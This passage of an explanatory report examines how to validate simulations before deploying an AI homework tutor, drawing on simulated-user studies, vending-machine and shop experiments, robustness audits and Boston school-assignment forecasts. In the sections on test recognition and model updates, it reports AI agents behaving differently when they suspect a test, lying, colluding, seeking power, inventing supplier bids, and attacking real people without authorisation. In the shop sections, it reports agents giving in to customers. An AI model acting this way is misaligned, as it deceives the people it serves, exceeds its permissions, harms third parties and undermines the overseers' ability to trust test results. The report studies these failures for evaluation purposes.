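Telling the simulator to behave more like a person is not a reliable fix. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. The agent's success rates with the simulator also moved further from its success rates with real people. The trial was small, with 50 tasks, and better prompts may exist.

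The definition of success needs checking with people too. Participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check had succeeded, and that a third of those that passed had failed or only partly succeeded. A school that counts a chat as successful whenever it ends with a correct answer could make similar mistakes.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated users both underestimated and overestimated how often an AI agent succeeds with real people. They chose 18 shopping tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, at which the agent had succeeded with simulated users 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time. The agent's average success rate was 50% with simulated users and 45.2% with American participants, but within a level the two rates differed by 15.1 percentage points on average. With the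 participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those with a simulated success rate of 60%.

Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be luck. Each simulated rate comes from five runs, and a task that the agent completes 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Luck is a poorer explanation for the drop from 60% to 39.0%. The agent's average over all the shopping tasks in simulation was 67.8%, so repeat runs should have raised the success rate on these tasks.

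The simulation was also less accurate for some people than for others. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated and real rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the white speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers. A school's simulation could likewise be least accurate for the pupils whose language differs most from the LLM's.

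Because the errors vary in size and direction, a school can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount. Both studies used adults acting out a customer's instructions, and neither involved teaching, so the size of the gap for a tutor working with real pupils is still unknown.

### When a model recognises a test

AI models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use. AISI tested whether recent Claude models would sabotage safety research, and stated in April 2026 that it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives the same warning about its own tests.

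A tutor that recognises tests can make a safety result look much stronger than it is. By the earlier calculation, 300 independent runs without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1%. But if the tutor recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in them, only 30 runs show how it acts when it takes the pupil to be real, and the limit rises to about 10%. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and nobody can measure the true one directly, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

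AI agents can also behave worse when they believe they are in a simulation. Petersson (2026), a co-founder of the testing company Andon Labs, says in the talk *Vending-Bench* that Claude Fable 5 considered keeping a customer's refund in a simulated business because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* adds that the model lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. This refusal suggests that the model did not treat everything in the simulation as harmless.

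An incident in July 2026 shows how hard such behaviour is to interpret. During a cybersecurity test with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, counts 19 such instances in 122 attempts and reports no known harm from them. It does not establish how far the model recognised that the people were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent concluded that a website was genuine, yet apparently treated the people on it as part of the test. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted one of the attacks and draws wider lessons about model behaviour and oversight.

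Testers can also be wrong about what is real. Anthropic found four incidents in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A school should therefore isolate a rehearsal from its real messaging system and never rely on telling the AI tutor that nothing is real.

These tests involved hacking and business, so they can't show how often a homework tutor would recognise a simulated pupil. Knowing that a pupil is simulated probably has less effect on whether the tutor can explain fractions than on its choices, such as whether to give in to a pupil who begs for the answer or whether to admit a mistake.

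### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs has run the same kind of agent in simulation and in the real world. In its Vending-Bench simulation, an LLM runs a vending-machine business. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* covers both, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the real shop in detail.

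| | Simulated business | Real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | Software | Anthropic employees |
| Result | $2,218, compared with $844 for a human | A loss |
| Lost track of facts | Believed that orders had arrived before they did | Gave customers a payment account that didn't exist; invented a colleague |
| Odd behaviour | Tried to close the business and report a $2 daily fee to the FBI | Promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer |
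| Gave in to customers | Did not come up | Gave discounts and free items; sold metal cubes for less than they had cost |

The simulation revealed that the agent could lose track of facts and then behave strangely. But it missed the agent's eagerness to please, which contributed to the shop's steepest loss, on the metal cubes. Petersson told PYMNTS that the main reason for the difference was that real customers could talk to the agent. The comparison is loose, since the models were different versions and employees of an AI company enjoy tricking an AI. But pupils who want to finish their homework also have a reason to trick one.

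In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase. With newer models, better tools and a rule that the agent must check prices and delivery times before making an offer, weeks with losses largely disappeared. Staff could still talk the agent into bad decisions, including an onion contract that American law forbids. After Anthropic also added an AI manager, discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this to the manager running on the same model as the shopkeeper and sharing its blind spots. A school that has one AI system check another's messages could have the same problem.

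The customers, who were employees, also grew tired of pressing for deals after some months, which may explain part of the improvement. Pupils might instead share tricks that work on the tutor, so a first week without problems would be weak evidence that the tutor will keep behaving well.

The second version of the simulation is harder. It draws on the real deployments and adds complications such as hostile suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Real use still produces surprises. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts that an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro managed a café and ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. The agent also told a customer who claimed to have a 99% discount how to use it. According to Petersson, the café lost about $6,000 before fixed costs, and Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5.

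Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result in the vending machine simulation that Petersson presented, and it was one of three Claude models that successively ran a real store in San Francisco. From March to June 2026, the store took in $17,194, while the models cost $15,744 to run. Unlike a vending machine, a store has to pay rent and attract passers-by, so the poor result can't be attributed to the models alone. Still, it shows that a top score in a simulation doesn't guarantee success in a related real job.

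### Starting a simulation from real records

As a remedy, Petersson proposes copying a real operation, including everything the agent has done and received so far, and continuing it in simulation. A radio station run by Gemini had played a marching song associated with the Nazi-era German army when a listener asked for it. The team copied the station and repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash played it about half the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Repeating the request gave the team a rough failure rate for each model instead of a single incident, although a model that never played the song in 25 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 11%.

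Petersson reports that agents in such copies show far fewer signs of suspecting that they are in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. The effect may therefore fade as the simulation adds more invented events. Asking the agent whether it is in a simulation, as Petersson did on stage, is a weak check because its answer may not reflect what affects its behaviour.

For the homework scheme, a tester could take a real chat, with permission and with names removed, stop it just before the pupil asks for the answer, and let a simulated pupil continue. The tester should also remove obvious clues, such as accounts called "Test Pupil 7" or 120 pupils who all joined at the same second. Removing every clue is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test environments had worked out the organisation's name and the identity of a human operator, despite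 countermeasures. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test runs that were hard to tell from real use, but still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation.

Records also contain only what happened under the old rules. When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, the model answered that there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open then. Similarly, messages sent between 7 and 9 p.m. can't show how many pupils would want help at 10 p.m.

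### Using several simulators and a few real people

Results can depend on which LLM plays the user. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, their agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Testing with several simulators reveals such differences. The simulators should differ in how they were built as well as in the underlying model. A school might use three simulated pupils: an LLM prompted to act as a pupil, a model trained on real chats, and a program that follows simple rules.

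Several simulators can agree and still be wrong. Most of the general-purpose simulators in the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues made the agent's task too easy, so averaging their results would not have removed the error. The study recommends running the broad comparison with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of the agents holds. A school could ask adult volunteers to act as pupils for perhaps 30 chats. Adults imitate children imperfectly, but they can haggle, misread and lose patience in ways that simulated users often don't.

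### Silent running beside real lessons

In silent running, the AI agent receives real messages as they arrive, but nobody acts on its output. Pupils would write to a human teacher as usual while the AI tutor drafted replies that no pupil saw. Teachers would then compare a sample of the drafts with the replies the human teacher had sent. Checking 300 drafts at 15 seconds each would take 75 minutes.

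In silent running, the tutor drafts replies to real pupils' messages, but the pupils see only the human teacher's replies. Because the messages are real, the tutor can't be misled by unrealistic pupils or tell from them that it is being tested. The school learns how the tutor responds to messages like "idk", how many of its drafts contain errors and how often it raises an alarm. It doesn't learn how pupils would respond to the drafts, because they are always responding to the teacher. A tutor that would give away an answer on the fifth request could look perfect if the teacher always settles the matter after the second. The school also doesn't learn whether a teacher would read the drafts carefully in normal use.

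Before the silent trial starts, the school needs a legal basis for sending pupils' messages to an AI system, and it has to inform families even though the pupils see no change. It must also decide who receives the tutor's alarms. If the silent tutor flags a message about self-harm that the teacher has missed, the school can't wait until the end of the trial to act on it.

### Testing again after every model update

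A new version of a model can be better in one respect and worse in another, as Andon Labs' 2026 simulations of Claude models illustrate. The details come from Petersson's talk, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

| Model | Business result | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Best in Petersson's comparison | Deceived others and sought power over them |
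| Opus 4.8 | Much worse than Opus 4.7 | Fewer price cartels; testers found no deception |
| Fable 5 | Worse than Opus 4.7 | Lied and colluded |
| Opus 5 | Record balance in the competitive version | Invented supplier bids, broke agreements, ignored complaints |

The pattern appears at more than one company. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A school that approved a tutor in September therefore can't be sure how the version its pupils get in January will behave.

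The school should ask the supplier to announce every change to the model, its instructions or its tools, and to keep the old version running until the school has tested the new one. The test can be a fixed set of replayed chats, seeded errors and pupils who press for answers. While testing a new tutor, the school should leave the simulated pupils unchanged, or it won't know whether they or the tutor caused a different result. It may not be able to do this for long, because the model that plays the pupils may be withdrawn. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but its maker had withdrawn it.

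A fixed set of test cases also becomes less useful the more it is used, because a supplier that knows the cases can tune the tutor to pass them. Keeping some cases secret and adding a few from each term's real chats would slow this down.

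## Checking that a result does not depend on the model or the prompt

If a simulated teacher misses so many wrong drafts that the homework scheme fails, the scheme may be at fault, or the cause may be something as trivial as the layout of the prompt that describes the teacher. The best teacher in AgentSchool changed with the underlying model, and so did the safest rule in institutional red-teaming. Before trusting a result, a school has to compare the simulation with whatever real data it has, then change arbitrary choices, such as the model and the prompt layout, and check whether the result still holds.

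### Fitting the simulation to real data

Calibration means adjusting a simulation's settings until its outputs match real data. For AgentSchool, Ye and colleagues write it as a search for the settings θ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ w_z · D( P_sim(z | θ), P_real(z) )

Here z is anything a researcher can observe both in the simulation and in a real school. P_sim and P_real are the distributions of z in the simulation and in the school, meaning how often each value occurs. D measures how far apart the two distributions are, and w_z is the weight the modeller gives to z.

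The two observables for the homework scheme might be how long the teacher keeps a draft open and how many messages a pupil sends in an evening. A simple choice for D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the percentages, so that 0 means the two distributions are identical and 1 means they do not overlap. All the figures below are invented.

| | Real evenings | Setting A | Setting B |
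|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts open for under 5 s / 5–20 s / over 20 s | 50 / 30 / 20% | 20 / 60 / 20% | 45 / 35 / 20% |
| Distance for reading time | – | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Pupils sending 0–5 / 6–15 / over 15 messages | 40 / 40 / 20% | 40 / 45 / 15% | 20 / 60 / 20% |
| Distance for messages | – | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Sum with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | – | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| Sum with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 | – | 0.10 | 0.17 |

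Setting B fits better if messages and reading time count equally, but setting A fits better if messages count four times as much. Ye and colleagues therefore consider a single realism score insufficient. A school that wants to know how many errors the teacher misses should give reading time the larger weight and choose B.

Ye and colleagues also give a formula for the theoretical limits they use where data are missing. A run passes only if φₖ(X₀:H) ≤ εₖ for every limit k, where φₖ measures how far the run departs from a theoretical expectation between step 0 and step H, and εₖ is the tolerance. For example, φ could be the largest rise in a pupil's mastery score in one lesson, with a tolerance of 0.2. A run in which a pupil jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 in a lesson would fail. Runs with largest gains of 0.05 and 0.15 would both pass, although one gain is three times the other. Limits like these can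 exclude absurd results but rarely help to choose between plausible ones.

### Matching averages with the wrong spread or the wrong cause

As in the Norwegian reading test, a simulation can match an average and still mislead. Suppose the real teacher spends 5 seconds on half the drafts and 25 seconds on the other half, an average of 15. A simulated teacher who spends 15 seconds on every draft has the same average. But if it takes at least 10 seconds to spot an error, the simulated teacher can catch errors in every draft and the real one in only half of them. Comparing the whole distributions, not just the averages, would reveal the mismatch.

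Even a simulation that matches the real distribution may do so for the wrong reason. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, point out that different processes among individuals can produce the same overall pattern. Reproducing the pattern therefore shows only that a process could explain it. In the homework scheme, the share of drafts that the teacher approves unedited might rise from 70% to 90% during the evening. A modeller could reproduce this rise with a teacher who gets tired, or with drafts that get better because the pupils with the hardest questions log off first. Both versions fit the data, but a shorter shift would help only if the teacher is tired. Seeded errors could again distinguish the two explanations.

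A good fit between a simulation and known findings is harder to interpret when the simulation uses LLMs, because their training data include the research literature. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a simulation may reproduce a known finding simply because the model has absorbed it. However, a model that knows a finding won't necessarily reproduce it. *Bias Cascade* (2026) told the models what effect to expect, and the simulations reproduced known effects no better than before.

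A good fit does not validate a simulation if the modeller used the same data to calibrate it. To avoid this, a school could set the teacher's reading speeds from September's logs and then test the simulation on October's.

### How much small changes can matter

A robustness check repeats a simulation with some details changed. Ye, Cao and colleagues, a different team from AgentSchool's, argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026) that a claim should be no stronger than the checks it has passed. They use two simulations as evidence.

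In the first, two LLM agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the second, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation post, repost and reply on a social network, and the researchers measure how many interactions are between agents on the same side. They run each version 30 times.

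| What the researchers changed | What happened with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | |
| Layout of the role description: paragraph, bullet list or table | Cooperation differed by up to 76 percentage points |
| Description of the game: neutral, moral or in terms of risk | Moral wording raised cooperation |
| Format of the record of earlier rounds | Mostly shifts of less than 10 points |
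| **Social network** | |
| How far connected agents already agree | Same-side interactions rose from 46% to 54% |
| Which side the best-connected agents are on | Same-side interactions ranged from 69% to 76% |
| Number of posts shown to each agent: 5 or 10 | Same-side interactions rose from 54% to 57% |
| How often agents are active | No significant change |
| How many rounds agents remember | No significant change |

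Five of the eight changes clearly affected an outcome, and two of them could reverse a researcher's answer. The agents mostly cooperated when their role description was a paragraph and mostly defected when it was a bullet list with the same meaning. On the social network, a small increase in initial agreement raised same-side interactions from a minority to a majority.

These two reversals have different implications. The layout of a prompt is not part of the social process, so a conclusion that depends on it is an artefact. Real social networks do differ in how much connected people agree, so if a conclusion depends on that, the researcher should report where it holds.

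The effect of layout also depended on the model. The same change moved cooperation by about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who had checked only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout doesn't matter.

Part of the gap could come from how the program handles unreadable answers. If it twice fails to interpret an agent's answer, it records a defection, so a layout that led to more unreadable answers would look less cooperative.

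Other researchers also find that only some details affect the results. In *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026), a study of a simulated epidemic, agents' names made no significant difference, but prompt changes that altered their situation did. In *Bias Cascade*, success in reproducing known effects depended on the model and the wording.

Testing one simulated person alone isn't enough. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a follow-up to the May paper by the same team, found that interaction can amplify or dampen an agent's sensitivity to a change, depending on the model and the change. In the letter-choosing game that Downes and colleagues rebuilt, the LLM leaned towards one letter when they tested it alone, but most full runs with the original prompt settled on the other.

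### A checklist for the homework scheme

Ye, Cao and colleagues recommend more checks for more ambitious claims. If a simulation is only used to suggest ideas, the researcher should check that the result isn't specific to one prompt, seed or model. Explaining why something happens requires more checks, and advising on policy requires the most. Choosing an arrangement for a school is a policy decision, so it falls in this last group.

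Researchers should first state the claim and decide which changes represent real differences and which shouldn't matter. Before looking at any results, they should also settle which changes to test and how to judge whether the claim still holds. They should then report the size and uncertainty of each effect, list what they didn't test, and classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. Finding no significant effect from a change doesn't prove that the claim is robust.

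For the homework scheme, the claim might be that at most three of 12 wrong drafts reach pupils.

| Choice | What to try | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | At least three models from different companies | The scheme passes with only one of them |
| Prompt wording | Several paraphrases of each instruction | "Check this draft" produces more edits than "review this draft" |
| Role descriptions | The same facts as a paragraph, a list and a table | The teacher becomes stricter when the layout changes |
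| Group size | 12, 30 and 120 pupils, with the teacher's time in proportion | A problem appears at only one size |
| Random seed | At least 20 seeds for each version | Results vary more between seeds than between arrangements |
| Time step | 5, 15 and 60 seconds | An urgent alert arrives in time only with short steps |

Testing every combination of three options for each choice except the seed would take 243 versions, or 4,860 runs with 20 seeds each. Changing one choice at a time would take 11 versions, or 220 runs, but it would miss combined effects, such as a layout that changes the result with GPT-5.2 but not with DeepSeek. The school could add the four missing combinations of model and layout, for a total of 300 runs.

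If the result changes with the prompt's layout, the school has no good reason to prefer the result from one layout over another. This is another reason to have the program, rather than the LLM, determine whether the simulated teacher skims a draft.

If an LLM writes the simulation program, the program can also depend on which LLM is used. In *ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the LLM has to build each simulation from 26 fixed operations, such as sending a message or transferring a resource, plus ordinary program logic. Across 193 tasks, the gap between the best and worst of five LLMs was 67.5 points out of 200 with unrestricted code and 25.9 with the fixed operations. The score reflects how well the programs worked and followed the request, and an LLM judged part of it. The smaller gap doesn't show that simulations built by different models would favour the same arrangement.

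### The dispute over LLM social simulation

Researchers disagree about how strongly LLM simulations can support a conclusion, even after such checks. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the case for them in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They cite a test on 70 experiments with representative American samples, in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. In another study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulation of each. The simulations predicted participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did.

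Anthis and colleagues also list five obstacles, all of which they consider solvable: too little diversity, inaccuracy about particular groups, a tendency to produce pleasing answers, human-looking answers produced by inhuman processes, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. For now, they recommend cautious use in pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms.

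Wu, Peng and colleagues call for explicit limits on claims based on simulations in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2026, first released in 2025). They would accept conclusions about the general pattern, but not about exact percentages or one person's decisions, if simulated people match the human average but vary too little. If the average is wrong too, they doubt that the simulation applies to real people at all. They also point out that published results conflict. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one study found some LLMs extremely forgiving, while another found that LLMs could respond to a single betrayal by defecting for the rest of the game.

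Larooij and Törnberg are more sceptical, arguing that LLMs may make agent-based models even harder to validate than older ones. Nobody can fully explain why an LLM gives a particular answer, the same prompt can produce different answers, and the model may fall back on stereotypes. The preprint of their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), classifies 35 studies by how the researchers validated their simulations. Only one relied mainly on internal consistency, the category that includes testing sensitivity to settings. Wu and colleagues, however, found at least partial sensitivity tests in 20 of 21 studies. The two counts are compatible because they cover different sets of studies and Wu and colleagues included even tests of a single factor.

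Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, focus on the simulated people's surroundings rather than the people themselves. They argue that outcomes often depend on who sees what, who acts first and what the rules allow, and that many simulations leave these details to the prompt. For example, to test a queue limit of 20 drafts, the program has to stop accepting new drafts at 20, because telling the simulated teacher about the limit does not test it. They also criticise researchers for presenting a few selected transcripts and saying little about how much runs differ.

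All four groups agree that convincing dialogue is not enough evidence, and all want stronger validation before anyone relies on these simulations for important conclusions. They disagree partly because they are judging different things. The best results that Anthis and colleagues cite come from simulated people who answer questions alone, whereas Larooij and Törnberg reviewed only simulations in which agents interact. An LLM might predict how teachers will answer a survey about AI but fail to predict the queue on a Sunday evening.

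They disagree more deeply about whether better models will solve the problem. Anthis and colleagues expect rapid progress to help. Wu and colleagues trace the lack of variety to the way LLMs learn, and Li and Tao's argument would apply even to a simulation with excellent agents. The evidence so far on simulated pupils gives little support for optimism, since newer models matched children's scores on the Norwegian reading test less closely than older ones did.

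### Simulated people are too alike

Anthis and colleagues illustrate the loss of variety with a game. Each of two players picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more if it is exactly one less than the other player's number. LLMs almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied much more, with a median of 17.

LLMs learn to produce likely text, which favours common responses over rare ones. Wu and colleagues call this tendency the "average persona". They reviewed 21 studies, 14 of which compared the simulation with human data. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variation, and most of those nine found less variation in the simulation than among real people.

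Balog and Bakken found that prompted LLMs' scores on the Norwegian reading test were distributed very differently from real pupils' scores. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, two groups of real pupils differed by 0.006, while the prompted LLMs differed from real pupils by at least 0.634.

Too little variety among simulated pupils is a particular problem for pupils at the margins, because a simulation can get the average right without representing them. Suppose 114 of the 120 pupils in the homework scheme send 8 messages each and the other 6 send 48 each, an average of 10 per pupil. A simulation in which every pupil sends 10 messages has the right average. If the school then considered a limit of 20 messages per pupil, the simulation would show no effect, but in reality each of the six pupils who ask for the most help would lose 28 messages.

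The same fault can hide the fact that a question is confusing. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) explains that difficulty estimates become unreliable when simulated test-takers vary too little, especially for easy questions that nearly all of them get right. In interviews cited by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, teachers also found that simulated students all used complex language, whatever their supposed level.

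Adding labels such as "has dyslexia" to the prompts may not help. Anthis and colleagues warn that a simulation can include more groups while portraying each as a uniform stereotype. Six simulated pupils with dyslexia might then all struggle in the same way.

Real data are a better starting point. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) simulates mathematics classes of 300 students, with a set number at each of four ability levels. The correlation between simulated and real performance ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, depending on the model and the grade. Models that were good at mathematics seemed to imitate struggling students less well. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) finds five types of learner in real students' answers and has an LLM simulate each type, but a pupil with an unusual difficulty may fit none of them. A school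 should therefore copy the full range of message counts and error rates from its records into the simulation, and report results separately for the pupils who need the most help.

### From a small simulated group to a large one

A school may rehearse the scheme with 12 simulated pupils and then offer it to 120. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, propose a way to predict which results will carry over. They write the effect of a social process in a group of N as:

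E(N) = Σ qⱼ(N) · Δⱼ(N) + interactions

Each j is a route by which information reaches people, qⱼ is the share of decisions it reaches, and Δⱼ is how much it changes each of those decisions. Suppose a teacher who finds a fault in the tutor warns three colleagues, and a warned teacher catches 20 percentage points more errors. In a department with four other teachers, the warning reaches three quarters of them and raises their average catch rate by 15 points. Among 60 colleagues, it reaches one in twenty and raises the average by 1 point, even though warned teachers respond exactly as before.

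Wu and Xiao found this pattern in a rule-based simulation where each agent that was treated badly told four others. As the group grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which the agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 75% to 1.3%, and gossip almost stopped affecting behaviour. When a public record replaced gossip, the share of decisions made with relevant information stayed near 93%. A shared log of the tutor's faults could similarly keep people informed in a large school.

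They also predicted that the group size at which gossip fails would be proportional to the number of people each message reaches multiplied by how long the message lasts, so doubling either would double the size. A first experiment, in which agents could remember only 20 reports, did not fit this prediction, but a revised experiment without the memory limit fitted it closely.

Reports about selfish partners can stop affecting decisions entirely in a group of LLM agents. Wu and Xiao had agents decide whether to give something to a partner, and planted one agent that always kept everything. With eight agents, the reports led to ten refusals to give. With 64 agents, no report affected any of 945 decisions.

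Other problems get worse as the group grows. If each pupil has a 2% chance of discovering a trick that makes the tutor reveal answers, the chance that at least one pupil finds it is 18% in a group of 10 and 91% in a group of 120. If the pupils share a group chat, whoever finds the trick can tell everyone else.

The wording of a report can also change whether group size affects the result. When a prompt gave the number of people who had complained about a partner, Wu and Xiao detected no additional effect of the stated group size. When it also gave the percentage, group size did affect the agents' decisions. A modeller who moves from 12 pupils to 120 should therefore test both wordings, giving simulated staff "three complaints" in some runs and "three complaints, 2.5% of pupils" in others.

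Wu and Xiao found that the direction of an effect was more stable than its size. Agents with no information about their partner gave about 60% of the time in one test and 93% a few days later, although the model's name had not changed. A report that the partner had been selfish still reduced giving. A school can likewise put more trust in a finding that a second teacher reduces missed errors than in a forecast of how many errors will remain.

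The method gives only rough estimates of where a process breaks down. For one published model, the predicted group size was too low by a factor of 2 to 2.5, and the experiments with LLMs all used one kind of giving game. In *Bias Cascade*, by contrast, increasing the number of agents by half or doubling it made no significant difference. But going from 12 pupils to 120 is a much larger increase, so this result offers a school little reassurance. Before relying on a small rehearsal, the modeller should list how warnings, tricks and requests for help spread, and calculate how many people each would reach at full size. If the reach changes substantially, the school needs some runs with all 120 pupils, even if most of them are simulated by simple rules that send messages at recorded times.

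## Comparing simulated forecasts with what happened in real institutions

A simulation of the homework scheme might produce the same result with every model and prompt and still be wrong about the real school. Suppose it predicts that adding a second teacher will cut the wrong messages reaching pupils from eight an evening to four. The school adds the teacher, and the number falls to seven. The simulation predicted the right direction but overestimated the change. Limiting the number of pupils might have cut the errors to three, in which case the simulation led the school to the wrong choice, but the school can't check this because it tried only one option.

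A forecast can be right about whether an option helps but wrong about how much it helps or which option is best. If a simulation predicts twice the real benefit for every option, it still ranks them correctly, but the school may pay for a teacher whose benefit doesn't justify the salary. If two options are nearly equal, a small error in the size of either benefit can put the worse one first. Correctly predicting whether options help is therefore weak evidence that a simulation should be used to set a budget or pick a plan.

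### Boston's school-assignment forecasts

The best test in education, which did not use LLMs, is in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2018). Pathak and Shi compared their forecasts of a reform in Boston with the choices that thousands of families then made.

Until 2013, Boston had three zones for elementary school admissions. Families ranked the schools in their zone and any others within a mile of home, and an algorithm assigned places using the rankings, priorities such as having a sibling at the school, and a lottery number. In 2014 the city replaced the zones with a separate list of schools for each home address. The average applicant for K1, the earlier of the two main entry grades, lost 16 options, kept nine and gained two or three. City leaders had asked Pathak and Shi to simulate the competing plans and used the results when choosing this one.

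Pathak and Shi published their forecasts in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014) before they had any data on the new choices, so they couldn't adjust the forecasts to fit. Their simulation first generated a set of applicants from four years of records. It then gave each family i a score for each school programme j:

uᵢⱼ = δ + Σ βₖ·xₖ + ε

Here δ is the school's general appeal, each x is a fact such as walking distance or whether a sibling attends, each β is the weight families gave that fact in the past, and ε is a random difference in taste. Each simulated family ranked the programmes by score, and the simulation ran the city's assignment algorithm on the rankings. Pathak and Shi repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

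For comparison, they also simulated families who followed a simple rule. These families preferred a child's current school, then a sibling's school, then a school in a better tier of test performance, and then the closest one. (Families of English learners also looked for a suitable language programme before considering the tier.)

The table gives the error across Boston's 14 neighbourhoods, calculated by squaring each neighbourhood's error, adding the squares and taking the square root. "Access" is a pupil's chance of a place in a top-tier school if the family ranks all such schools first. The last two columns show the forecasts rerun with the families who actually applied.

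| Outcome | Grade | Choice model | Simple rule | Choice model, real applicants | Simple rule, real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (percentage points) | K1 | 13 | 26 | 5 | 22 |
| | K2 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 22 |
| Pupils without a place | K1 | 22 | 30 | 7 | 8 |
| | K2 | 41 | 34 | 14 | 15 |

The choice model clearly beat the simple rule for K1 but did slightly worse on both outcomes for K2, the grade in which compulsory schooling begins. Its 95% range for the number of pupils without a place contained the true number in only two of the 14 neighbourhoods.

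Most of the error came from mispredicting who would apply. Pathak and Shi expected 1,482 children already in the system to apply for K2, but 2,051 did. They expected 2,196 new applicants, but only 1,875 applied. They also expected 30.8% of K2 applicants to be English learners, but the true share was 14.6% because another office had changed the test used to classify them. Families' preferences hardly changed. When Pathak and Shi refitted the model to the choices families made after the reform, its forecasts of these outcomes were no more accurate.

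A simulation of the homework scheme could fail in the same way. It might describe perfectly how each pupil writes to the tutor but underestimate the queue because the school expected 120 pupils and 160 logged on. Pathak and Shi recommend repeating a simulation with a range of values for such inputs and reporting whether the conclusion still holds.

### Whether Boston picked the right plan

Nobody can observe how the rejected plans would have worked, so Pathak and Shi built the best reference they could by simulating eight plans, including the old zones. This simulation used the preferences and applicants recorded after the reform. They then counted how often an earlier simulation ranked two plans in the opposite order from this reference, ignoring trivial differences.

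The choice model reversed 5% of comparisons when it used out-of-date preferences but the real applicants, and 16% when the applicants were also from before the reform. The simple rule reversed 32%, and tossing a coin would reverse half. The choice model was therefore worth using, even though errors about the applicants roughly tripled its reversals.

In the Allston-Brighton neighbourhood, the errors changed the adopted plan's rank for access to good schools in K1. The plan came third of the eight when simulated with pre-reform applicants, but seventh in the reference simulation, ahead of only the old zones. Pathak and Shi conclude that Boston might have chosen another plan with a better forecast of who would apply. However, the city also cared about travel and school capacity, so access in one neighbourhood would not have decided the choice on its own.

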